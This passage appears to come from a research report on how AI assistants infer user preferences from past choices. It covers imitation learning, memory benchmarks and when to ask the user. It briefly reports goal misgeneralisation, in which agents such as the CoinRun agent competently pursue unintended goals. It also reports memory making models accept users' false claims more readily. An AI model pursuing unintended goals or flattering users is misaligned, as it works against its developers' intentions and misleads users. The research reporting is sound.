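Here each f is a feature of the path, each θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and each β is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that concern. If β is zero for the laptop, the demonstrations are equally probable whatever the value of its θ. Standard methods use a single β for all features, so they treat inconsistency as indifference. A traveller whose past seats are a random mix of aisle and window may not mind where they sit, or may have a preference but have let the airline assign their seats.

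### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

A system can also copy a person without working out what they want. In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, engineers train a system to predict what the person would do in each state. This works while the system stays in states like those in its examples, but its own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar states.

Suppose an assistant arranges a long trip in 100 steps, and makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps as long as everything so far matches what the traveller would have done. After a mistake, such as booking a hotel for the wrong night, it faces situations that are not in the record of the traveller's choices, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. In that case it averages 4.9 mistakes per trip, compared with 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others. On a trip of 200 steps the worst-case average is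 18.8, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) identified this problem of compounding errors and derived a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. They proposed training over several rounds, in which control passes gradually from the expert to the learner. In a later method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert provides the right action for the states the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on those answers. This requires the expert to keep providing answers during training.

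For years this seemed to show that learning from a fixed record was inherently worse than learning with an expert on call. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the gap disappears when the training penalty is the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. Summed over a whole demonstration, this penalty controls the chance that the learner departs from the expert at any point, rather than its error rate per step. A departure can cost at most the total reward for the task, R, so the expected loss is at most about

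R × log(number of candidate policies) / number of demonstrations

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The bound applies to an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. It can still grow with the length of the task, either because every step earns a reward, which increases R, or because the learner needs a separate rule for each step and so has more to learn.

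| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward is fixed | Not at all | In proportion to length |
| Every step earns a reward | In proportion to length | With the square of length |

In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with the total reward held to a fixed scale, longer tasks didn't make the imitator worse. But the result requires the expert's true policy to be among the candidates. Foster and colleagues also prove that growth with the square of the task's length is unavoidable in the worst case if every step earns a reward and the expert's choices are partly random, as when a traveller books different flights in identical circumstances. This holds even when the learner uses one rule throughout.

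Robots face a further difficulty because their steering angles will never match a person's exactly, whereas a booking assistant can pick exactly the flight the traveller would have picked. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that would settle down on its own. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two systems equally well, and the control that steadies one destabilises the other. A learner can escape this result by committing to several actions at a time, or by using a more complex kind of randomness in its choices. Simple cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough.

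Current robots still have this problem. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce it, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that low imitation error doesn't guarantee success once a robot acts on its own. Success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will meet.

### Copying the wrong cue

In the example that opens *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), a system learns to drive from video of a human driver. The video shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the system drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A system that never saw the dashboard would have had to learn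 to brake in response to the pedestrian.

Unlike the bowl beside the cup, the brake light varies, but it is misleading because it is an effect of the driver's choice. A booking record could contain something similar. If an airline adds a lounge code to every direct booking, an assistant could learn to choose direct flights when it sees the code. A new search has no code yet, so the assistant would book the one-stop flight.

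De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by showing the learner the expert's previous action. The expert's actions tend to persist, so each one predicts the next well. All the learners predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those shown the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game that compared a system that saw the car's past positions with one that did not.

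| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the human driver (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The system with more information predicted the human more accurately but drove worse, so an engineer who chose between the two by how well they fitted the record would have picked the worse driver.

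Learning a reward function instead of copying actions doesn't remove the danger. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's comparisons between pairs of behaviours were based on the wrong features, even with many comparisons.

The problem persists in recent systems. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, added a small network to π0.5, a large robot-control model, to correct its mistakes. A human operator took over when the robot went wrong, and the small network learned the difference between the operator's action and the large model's. In the obvious design, the small network receives the large model's action as an input. Because the training target subtracts that action, the network can copy it with the sign reversed, and then has to learn the operator's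 whole action from a few takeovers. Guo and colleagues prove that this solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the flaw.

In a small set of simulated trials, the robot had to place a soft pad on a target. The large model succeeded 57.5% of the time alone and 40.0% with the confused correction. When the small network received only the size of the large model's intended movement, success rose to 95.0%.

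That fix was easy because the researchers knew which input to remove. De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general method for cases where nobody knows. They train a policy that can work from any subset of the inputs, try different subsets, and keep the one that earns the most reward or agrees best with an expert. On the two control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of trial runs. The method requires a reward signal or an available expert, and inputs that the system can separate into meaningful parts. To use it, a booking assistant would have to make some experimental bookings or ask the traveller about hypothetical ones.

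### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system may act skilfully in a new setting and still pursue something nobody wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the end and usually ignored the coin.

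The reward function correctly rewarded only getting the coin. But going right had led to the same reward in every training level and was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider it potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incapable one.

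The researchers needed another experiment to identify the wrong goal. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, they made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the part of the agent that estimates how promising each situation is gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions.

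These agents learned from rewards rather than from a person's choices, but the ambiguity is the same as in inverse reinforcement learning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it goal-environment ambiguity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain how AI models can come to act against their developers' intentions.

It is hard to predict which of the goals that fit its training a system will learn. In another test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to reach one object in a maze, or two in sequence, and tested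 them on 276 object pairs.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, although training had never required a choice between two rewarded objects. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change what the agent preferred. The results show that consistent behaviour in new situations is poor evidence that a system has learned the intended preference. But the agents were small networks in toy mazes, so the results give no estimate of how often a large language model would learn the wrong goal from a booking history.

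Variety in training helps more than volume. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps learned the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agent by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze, where the agent relied on the goal's usual location near one corner until the goal's position varied over quite a large area.

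### Testing whether the demonstrations suffice

A system can estimate how far its behaviour might fall short of what the person wants, though it can't measure the actual shortfall. Early guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning were too loose to be useful. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) calculated in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two of them would require between 64,963 and 3,654,126 demonstrations in simple grid worlds, depending on the guarantee and the level of performance required.

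Their own test measures regret on a scale set by the best policy and a random one:

regret = (value of best policy − value of system's policy) / (value of best policy − value of random policy)

A regret of 0 means the system does as well as possible, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. The test has four steps:

1. The system draws many candidate rewards from its current beliefs about the person.
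2. It calculates the regret of its current policy under each candidate.
3. It sorts the results and finds the level that 95% of them don't exceed, adding a margin because it has only a sample.
4. If that level is below a threshold the person has set, it stops asking for demonstrations. Otherwise it requests another.

The earlier flight calculation illustrates this, with regret in dollars for simplicity. After one direct booking, there is still a 12% chance that the traveller values avoiding a stop at $20 rather than $100. If the direct flight costs $75 more today, the assistant plans to book it, which would waste $55 if the lower value is correct. Because 12% is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows, the bound on regret is $55. A second direct booking reduces that chance to 2% and the bound to zero.

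In simulated tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that the test rarely declared the demonstrations sufficient too early. Such errors stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were poor. The test did much better than a simpler rule that stops once the system's policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations. That rule can easily stop too early, because the policy also stays the same when the demonstrations repeat one another, as the traveller's ten bookings do.

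Letting the system choose the state for the next demonstration reduced the number of demonstrations needed by about 13%. In a study with 11 people, the test required demonstrations in about a quarter of the states, compared with 45% to 69% for the alternatives. Participants rated the final behaviour higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The 95% figure is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it. Trinh and colleagues assume that the system considers the same features as the person and has a suitable model of how they choose. In the flight calculation, both candidates describe someone who dislikes stops to some degree, so the bound doesn't account for a traveller who only wants to be on time for a meeting. The bound also applies only to the task the system was given to evaluate, so a good result on the Monday flight doesn't guarantee one on a trip with different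 choices.

### Demonstrations that vary the doubtful feature

When a feature is the same in every demonstration, more of the same won't show how much the person values it. That takes a demonstration in which only that feature changes, such as an early direct flight on a different airline. *Physical AI* similarly suggests prioritizing new conditions once repetition brings diminishing returns.

Merker and colleagues built a robot that works out which features to ask about. It measures how much each feature varied across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which people did or didn't attend to it. Unusually large variation suggests that people neglected the feature. The robot then names the feature, asks for demonstrations that take it into account, and gives those demonstrations more weight for that feature. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five targeted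 ones, it generally learned faster than a robot that asked about features at random.

Twelve people also corrected a real robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, first showed what it had learned, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where the full range of performance is 1, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, while the other two approaches made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. The effect was consistent but small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself.

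Finding the gap can be the harder part. A test for large variation tends to miss a feature that couldn't vary. If every flight before nine was on one airline, someone who always flew before nine would seem to have chosen that airline deliberately. The robot also needs to have the right feature on its list. Merker and colleagues used a language model to pick out the relevant features, so the result depends partly on that model's assumptions about what people care about.

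### Caution outside the observed range

When new demonstrations aren't available, the assistant can still check whether each feature of a case lies within the range it has seen, and trust its inference only if they all do. If any feature falls outside that range, it can plan for the worst remaining candidate, as the robot in Lavaland did, or wait and ask the traveller.

An assistant that applies this rule strictly will stop on almost every trip. If a feature varies continuously and the new trip is of the same kind as ten earlier ones, the feature's value has a 9 in 11 chance of falling within the range of those ten. With 20 independent features, the chance that all of them fall within range is less than 2%, so the assistant would treat about 98 out of 100 ordinary trips as unfamiliar.

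The rule can also be too lenient. Suppose the record includes trips with stops and trips with tight schedules, but none with both. A one-stop flight that lands an hour before a meeting is within range on each feature, though the traveller has never faced the combination. To apply the rule sensibly, the assistant needs to know which features matter and which interact, but that is part of what it was trying to learn from the record.

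### One record, three questions

The ten bookings were all for work. Each time, the traveller flew alone to the same city on a Monday morning, on the same airline, and paid about $60 extra for a direct flight. Three new decisions show how much we can infer from this record.

Next Monday the traveller has to make the same trip, with the same flights available at the same prices. The assistant doesn't know whether the traveller cares about stops, punctuality or the airline, but it doesn't need to, because the usual direct flight satisfies all three. The main uncertainty is the roughly 8% chance that the traveller would choose differently this time. Booking it is a reasonable guess, and if the guess is wrong, the traveller has spent $60 unnecessarily.

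In August the traveller wants to take a family of four on holiday. The direct flight now costs $240 more in total and is on a different airline, and nobody has a meeting to reach. A traveller who hates changing planes might still pay the extra. One who only wanted to be on time would probably take the cheaper flight, and one who is loyal to their usual airline would want its flight even with a stop. All three would have made the same ten bookings, so the record doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others. It does make it unlikely that the traveller always takes the cheapest flight, which weakly supports booking direct. The record contains nothing about what the other three people want.

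Suppose an assistant has a record of ten flights a traveller booked for client meetings, and the client offers to hold the next meeting by video. The assistant now has to infer whether the traveller would want to go at all. Each booking was a choice between flights, made after the traveller or an employer had decided on the trip, so staying at home was never one of the options. Someone who loves these trips and someone who dreads them would have booked the same ten flights, and a hundred more bookings of the same kind wouldn't help the assistant tell them apart.

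## Using records of past sessions

So far the assistant has worked from a list of bookings, each with its price and alternatives. An assistant built on a language model usually starts with messier records, such as old conversations, confirmation emails, and logs of clicks and searches, most of which have nothing to do with flights. It typically turns them into a guess in five steps, and each step can lose information.

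1. It records events. For Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTrail*, an entry consists of a time, a web address, a page element and an action such as a click. Logs like this show what the person did but rarely what they considered and rejected. They can also miss the end of the story. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes a Google feature that lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and searches. It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day.
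2. It retrieves the entries that look relevant, usually by comparing their meaning with that of the request. The prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) insert the 20 most similar memories. A system that always fetches a fixed number will return something even if nothing in the history is relevant.
3. It summarises what it found as a preference, such as "prefers direct flights". The summary usually omits the circumstances, such as who paid.
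4. It decides whether the preference applies to the present request.
5. It acts, and may fail to carry out a preference it has inferred correctly.

### How much each step loses

Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in *AdaptArena*. They created ten personas, each with one preference in each of twelve categories, such as diet, brand and means of transport. A language model played each persona on a shopping site, a discussion forum and a map site. For example, when given the instruction "I prefer driving" and a question about travel time, it looked up the route by car. This produced 120 sessions, one for each preference of each persona.

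The agents under test then received 480 new tasks, half of which depended on one unstated preference and half on two. For each task, the agent retrieved two of the persona's sessions and passed the screenshots to a small language model, which wrote down the preference it detected. The agent added this to its instructions before starting the task. Gemini 3 Pro did best of the six models tested.

| Stage | Tasks (of 480) |
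|---|---|
| The agent retrieved a session with the right kind of preference | 345 |
| Its actions matched the preference | 133 |
| It completed the task | 75 |

The other five models completed between 50 and 72 tasks. Most of the loss came after retrieval, although the sessions contained enough information. Two people who looked at 60 of them identified the preference 86% of the time. A language model judged whether the agent's actions matched the preference, so the second row doesn't distinguish agents that misread the sessions from agents that read them correctly but didn't act on them.

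Agents failed at different steps for different preferences. They retrieved the right session only 5% of the time when the preference was whether to save items to a wishlist or add them to the cart, because the two pages look similar in screenshots. When the shopper liked to filter products, agents retrieved the right session 75% of the time but then acted on the preference in only 3.3% of cases, often sorting the products instead.

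Shin and colleagues also varied what the agent had to go on. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Information available | Tasks completed (of 480) |
|---|---|
| No history | 37 |
| Sessions of a persona with contradictory preferences | 36 |
| The persona's own sessions | 75 |
| A correct list of all the persona's preferences | 328 |
| Only the preference the task needed | 398 |

Another persona's sessions did not help, so the improvement from 37 to 75 came from information about the right person. The difference between 328 and 398 is due to the model having to pick the relevant preference from a correct list. Combining preferences was harder still. With the persona's own sessions, the model completed 23% of tasks that depended on one preference and 8% of those that depended on two.

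### Raw history or a summary

An assistant can put the raw history into the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers, instead of summarizing it. The model can then reinterpret old events for each new request, but it may overlook the few entries that matter. A summary is shorter and easier for the user to correct, but the assistant writes it before knowing the next request. For example, "prefers direct flights" would be a fair summary of ten business trips, but it would mislead an assistant planning a family holiday.

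*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on tasks involving deliveries, local services and travel. It scattered more than 2,000 preferences of 56 invented users through conversations and logs of orders and searches. The models worked from the full history, from their own notes, or from entries retrieved by similarity. The table gives the average success rate over four attempts at each task.

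| Model | Full history | Own notes | Retrieved entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.0% | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0% | 23.1% | 20.5% |

Notes lowered the scores of the six model configurations that did best with the full history and raised the scores of the five that did worst. Notes seem to help models that can't handle a long history and to deprive stronger models of useful detail. Even when the researchers supplied the correct preferences, the DeepSeek and Claude models averaged only 52.7% and 51.2%, so storage wasn't the only problem. Agents often chose popular or highly rated items instead of what the user liked.

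Summaries worked better than the raw history in *PersonaTrail*, where that history was a log of individual clicks. A language model browsed real websites as 100 invented users, with five to eight sessions for each preference. Yang and colleagues' memory system, PacMem, keeps a dated account of each episode and a separate list of recurring preferences. The table shows how often Gemini 3 Flash succeeded using each part.

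| What the agent used | Tasks that depended on a preference | Requests for a page seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes and preferences | 45.3% | 62.5% |
| Episodes only | 37.5% | 56.8% |
| Preferences only | 36.5% | 28.9% |
| Raw log | 29.6% | 10.6% |

The two studies probably disagree because click logs contain much more irrelevant detail than conversations and orders, so summarising the logs removes more noise. The users in *PersonaTrail* also had a single, stable preference on each matter, which makes a summary less likely to mislead. Keeping the episodes alongside the preferences worked best, and also lets an assistant check which trips "prefers direct flights" is based on.

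*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on a simulated Android phone, giving them either the full log or only retrieved entries. Neither method was consistently better. One model did better with retrieved entries and another with the full log. Adding irrelevant entries to the full log raised all three models' scores, so differences of a few points in this comparison may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the main test, completed 44% of tasks that depended on the user's preferences. Only 2% of its failures on these tasks came from identifying the wrong preference, while 27% came from satisfying only some of the user's preferences. Most of the rest came from not asking the user enough.

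### One-off requests, preferences and routines

Someone who orders sushi on a Friday may be acting on a whim, a lasting taste or a weekly habit. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts phone requests into three similar types. A one-off request has little precedent in the user's history. A preference, such as always shopping in the same app, recurs, so an agent can use it to complete a vague instruction. A routine, such as checking the weather at the same time each day, recurs more often and in similar circumstances, so an agent might suggest it without being asked.

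This benchmark uses about 20,000 real records from 91 Android users over two months, unlike the benchmarks with invented users. Lyu and colleagues treated the first 80% of each user's records as history and drew test cases from the rest. They scored each later request on how closely it resembled past ones and how consistent the times and settings were. The scores formed three overlapping clusters, and the researchers matched these to the three types. Annotators then checked the candidates and kept 775 preference cases and 215 routine cases. Some users had no clear routine.

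For the preference cases, the researchers removed instruction details that the history could supply, such as which app to use. They then compared the agent's steps with the user's own, using a score that penalises early mistakes most. Without history, six agents scored 39 to 55 on complete instructions and 15 to 27 on vague ones. They usually chose a similar type of action either way, but with vague instructions they might open the wrong app.

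History recovered part of the loss. The model Qwen3-VL scored 52.9 with complete instructions.

| Information added to the vague instruction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6 |
| Recent records | 33.2 |
| Similar records | 35.4 |
| A summary of the user's profile | 35.2 |
| Groups of past requests with similar wording and similar steps | 42.3 |

The last row is the researchers' own method, HIM-Agent. Its score fell to 37.3 when it ignored the steps and grouped requests mainly by wording, which suggests that people's actions reveal preferences that their instructions leave out. The comparison is somewhat too strict for all the methods, because an agent that reached the same result by a different route would lose points.

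Agents were much worse at recognising when to leave the user alone. The routine test included 100 moments that called for no suggestion. GPT-5.1 made a suggestion anyway at 62 of them, and four of the other five agents did so at 94 or more. HIM-Agent reduced GPT-5.1's false alarms to 49.

### Changed habits and exceptions

Suppose the traveller books ten direct flights and then three with a stop. The earlier Bayesian calculation ignores the order of the bookings, so it gives odds of more than a million to one that avoiding a stop is worth $100 to the traveller rather than $20. The assistant would keep booking direct flights even though the traveller may no longer want them.

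It can allow for change by giving older bookings less weight. If each booking counts 70% as much as the one after it, the belief in $100 changes as follows.

| Bookings after ten direct flights | Equal weights | Older bookings count less |
|---|---|---|
| One with a stop | Over 99.9% | 93% |
| Two with a stop | Over 99.9% | 44% |
| Three with a stop | Over 99.9% | 10% |

With the lower weights, a single exception barely matters, but three in a row reverse the conclusion. The 70% is an assumption that suits some habits better than others. It shouldn't apply to a food allergy, for example, which should keep its full weight even if the person mentioned it only once, three years ago.

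After the first one-stop booking, the assistant can't tell from the number of bookings alone whether the user's preference has changed or the trip was an exception. If the direct flights had sold out, it was probably an exception. If the user had just taken a new job, moved to another city or had to work with a smaller budget, a lasting change is more likely. Otherwise the assistant has to wait for the next booking or ask.

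Benchmarks differ on whether a single event is evidence of a preference. *AdaptArena* provides only one session for each preference, so an agent can succeed only by generalising from it. *PersonalAlign* would generally class an isolated event as a one-off. A system tuned for *AdaptArena* could therefore infer preferences too readily from real records.

*VitaBench 2.0* includes preferences that appear, disappear or shift between tasks. Average scores generally fell over each user's first ten tasks, whether models had the full history or relied on memory. The history also grew during those tasks, so the decline could be due to its length as well as to the changing preferences. Length alone can lower performance. In *PersonaTrail*, where preferences never change, one older memory system found the page a user had seen before in 34% of cases with short histories and 4% with long ones.

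People can tell the assistant that something has changed, but it may not retain the information. In Venkatachary's example, a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. The assistant may also miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner. A correction should override the entries it contradicts. Otherwise, a search for restaurants could return several old steak dinners but not the correction.

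### Choices made for someone else

Even a large, consistent set of records may reflect another person's preferences. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. The assistant may conclude that the user loves golf, when the user goes there because of a son. A receipt for heavy metal tickets may be for a brother's birthday present, and several members of a household may share one video account.

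To catch these mistakes, the assistant needs evidence about who benefited from each choice. Counting events isn't enough, since a devoted parent may visit the golf course more often than a keen golfer. A passenger's name, a delivery address or a gift message can show who the choice was for. The assistant can also check what the person does alone. A user who has never played without the son or bought clubs for themselves probably doesn't go to the course for the golf. When the traveller books for a colleague, the assistant should store the colleague's name with the flight, because a summary such as "booked an aisle seat" would later look like the traveller's own taste.

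### Choices the assistant influenced

If an assistant concludes that the traveller likes direct flights, it may start filling them in automatically. Each time the traveller accepts one, the record gains another direct booking, and the assistant becomes more confident in its conclusion, even though its own suggestion helped produce that booking.

The size of this error depends on how often people change a pre-filled choice. Suppose travellers who would have picked the one-stop flight change a pre-filled direct flight only 30% of the time. In the earlier example, a traveller who would pay $100 to avoid a stop then ends up on the direct flight 96% of the time, and one who would pay $20 does so 74% of the time. Accepting the direct flight therefore multiplies the odds in favour of $100 by only 1.3, compared with 7.4 for a free choice. Three accepted bookings should raise the assistant's belief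 in the $100 figure from 50% to 69%, but counting them as free choices would raise it to 99.8%.

Changing the pre-filled flight, however, is just as informative as freely choosing the one-stop flight. In this example, both kinds of traveller make the effort equally often, so that rate cancels out when they are compared.

To make these adjustments, the assistant has to know what it suggested. The records in *PersonalAlign* contain the user's instruction, the time, the setting, the actions and the screens. A screen might show a completed form, but the record has no entry for who completed it. An assistant could log its own suggestions and sometimes leave a field blank instead of filling it in. If the traveller still picks direct flights then, the habit is probably their own.

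### Habits carried into another domain

Google's engineers call it "tunnel vision" when an assistant relies too heavily on a personal detail. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee. In another, someone training for a marathon asks which socks to buy, and the assistant considers only running socks.

Whether a habit carries over to another domain depends on the reason for it. *VitaBench 2.0* gives the example of a user who avoids spicy food because of a stomach condition. That reason applies equally to restaurants and home delivery. But if a user orders from one delivery app because it is cheap, the assistant can infer little about where they want to eat out. If the assistant doesn't know the reason, it can look for the same pattern in a second domain. A traveller who pays extra for direct trains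 as well as direct flights probably dislikes changing in general.

Privacy rules can bar an assistant from inferring the reason for a choice. Google's feature is designed to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. An assistant that followed this rule could note that a traveller always books an aisle seat, but should not guess that the traveller has a bladder condition and plan meetings around it. The rule would also prevent it from recognising some preferences that do carry over to other situations.

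A remembered preference can be useful without governing the whole answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) has models choose between ignoring a past preference, partly retaining it while doing the task, and letting it dominate. For the trip to Australia, partly retaining the preference might mean including one good café in Melbourne.

### Over-personalisation

Over-personalisation means applying remembered preferences where they don't belong. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with 1,700 questions based on the long conversations of 20 speakers. Some questions had nothing to do with the user's interests. Others contained a false claim or invited the assistant to repeat itself. Across the models tested, adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini, where higher is better. MemU is a memory system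 that summarises past conversations.

| What the test measured | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving personal details out of unrelated answers | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Resisting a false factual claim | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Rejecting a false memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |
| Varying its answers | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |

The first row overstates the harm, since a model without memories has none to bring up. The second row is more worrying. The question contained the false claim both with and without the user's history, but the model accepted it more readily with the history, so memory made its answers more flattering as well as less relevant.

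Better recall didn't prevent this. MEMOS, a summarising system, scored 78 on a separate test of remembering past conversations, compared with 49 for simple retrieval, but it scored only 42 on *OP-Bench*, where simple retrieval scored 56. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved entries even for unrelated questions, and that models gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

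In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that suit a chat but not a formal letter. Their ten invented users had asked for things like jokes, emojis or a nickname, and the models wrote to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models could recall the preferences perfectly, yet each applied between 38% and 86% of the unsuitable ones. The researchers then told four of the models to use only preferences that suited the task.

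| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | After the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

A sentence or two from the developer therefore makes a large difference, and it can also lead the assistant to use memories more. One prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tells the assistant to look for connections to the user's life in every request, and to omit a memory only if it is completely unrelated and including it would mislead. *BenchPreS* covers only cases where annotators could clearly tell what was suitable, so its results don't show how well the instruction works in borderline cases.

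Models often use a preference even when they can identify it as unsuitable. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 only to judge which preferences applied in the *BenchPreS* cases, and it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When they asked it to write the letter, a judge scored the presence of those same preferences at 9.4 out of 10.

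Jang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the request for an answer. In several models, mentioning that an answer would be needed shifted the judgement towards applying preferences, though the models still distinguished suitable from unsuitable ones about as well as before. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's internal score for "apply" reduced the problem. Making the model state its decision about each preference before writing also helped. For Gemma 4, this second method cut the presence of unsuitable preferences from 9.4 to 1.8, but the score for including suitable ones also fell, from 8.2 to 6.8.

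## Deciding whether to infer or to ask

A person's past choices rarely show for certain what they want. In the flight example above, after the traveller booked one direct flight, there was an 88% chance that avoiding a stop is worth $100 to them and a 12% chance that it is worth only $20. The assistant can act on that estimate or ask the traveller. It should ask when it expects the answer to improve the booking enough to justify the interruption.

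### What an answer is worth

Today the direct flight costs $80 more than the one-stop flight. Booking it leaves the traveller $20 better off if avoiding a stop is worth $100, and $60 worse off if it is worth $20. With the 88% written to one more digit, the expected gain from booking direct is

0.881 × $20 − 0.119 × $60 ≈ $10.50

An assistant that can't ask should therefore book the direct flight.

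An assistant that can ask might learn which value is right. If the answer is $100, it books direct, as it would have without asking. If the answer is $20, which has a 12% chance, it books the one-stop flight and saves the traveller $60. A fully reliable answer is therefore worth about $7.15 on average. The assistant should ask only if the traveller would rather accept the time and annoyance of answering than lose $7.15.

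Decision theorists call this amount the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for any question q as

VoI(q) = sum of P(answer) × V(belief after that answer) over all answers − V(current belief)

Here V is the expected value of the best action under a given belief. The system subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each possible question. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is above zero.

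An answer has value only if it could change what the system does. The table keeps the belief at 88% and varies the price.

| Extra cost of the direct flight | Booking without an answer | Value of a certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | Direct | $0 |
| $40 | Direct | $2.40 |
| $80 | Direct | $7.15 |
| $90 | Direct | $8.35 |
| $95 | One-stop | $4.40 |
| $120 | One-stop | $0 |

An assistant that asked whenever its confidence fell below 90% would ask in all six cases, although in two of them the answer couldn't affect the booking.

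People also give careless answers. If the traveller's reply would be wrong one time in ten, it is worth about $4.70 at the $80 price. An overconfident assistant undervalues answers. For example, if it counts two "book again" clicks as fresh decisions, its belief rises to 99.8% and it values the answer at 15 cents. The decision rule can't correct this, because it takes the belief as given.

### What a question costs

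*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that used this kind of reasoning. LookOut estimated the chance that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the chance was below a lower threshold, asked if it was between the lower threshold and a higher one, and opened the calendar if it was above the higher one.

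The flight example has similar thresholds. If a question costs the traveller $5, the assistant should book the one-stop flight when it thinks the $100 value is less than 25% likely to be right, ask between 25% and 92%, and book direct above 92%. If a question costs $10, it should ask only between 50% and 83%, so an assistant at 88% should book direct. At $15, there is no longer a range in which it should ask.

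Horvitz observed that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, whereas failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry. His LookOut system therefore waited longer before interrupting when the user had a long message to read. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. A booking assistant could similarly narrow the search to two flights and let the traveller choose.

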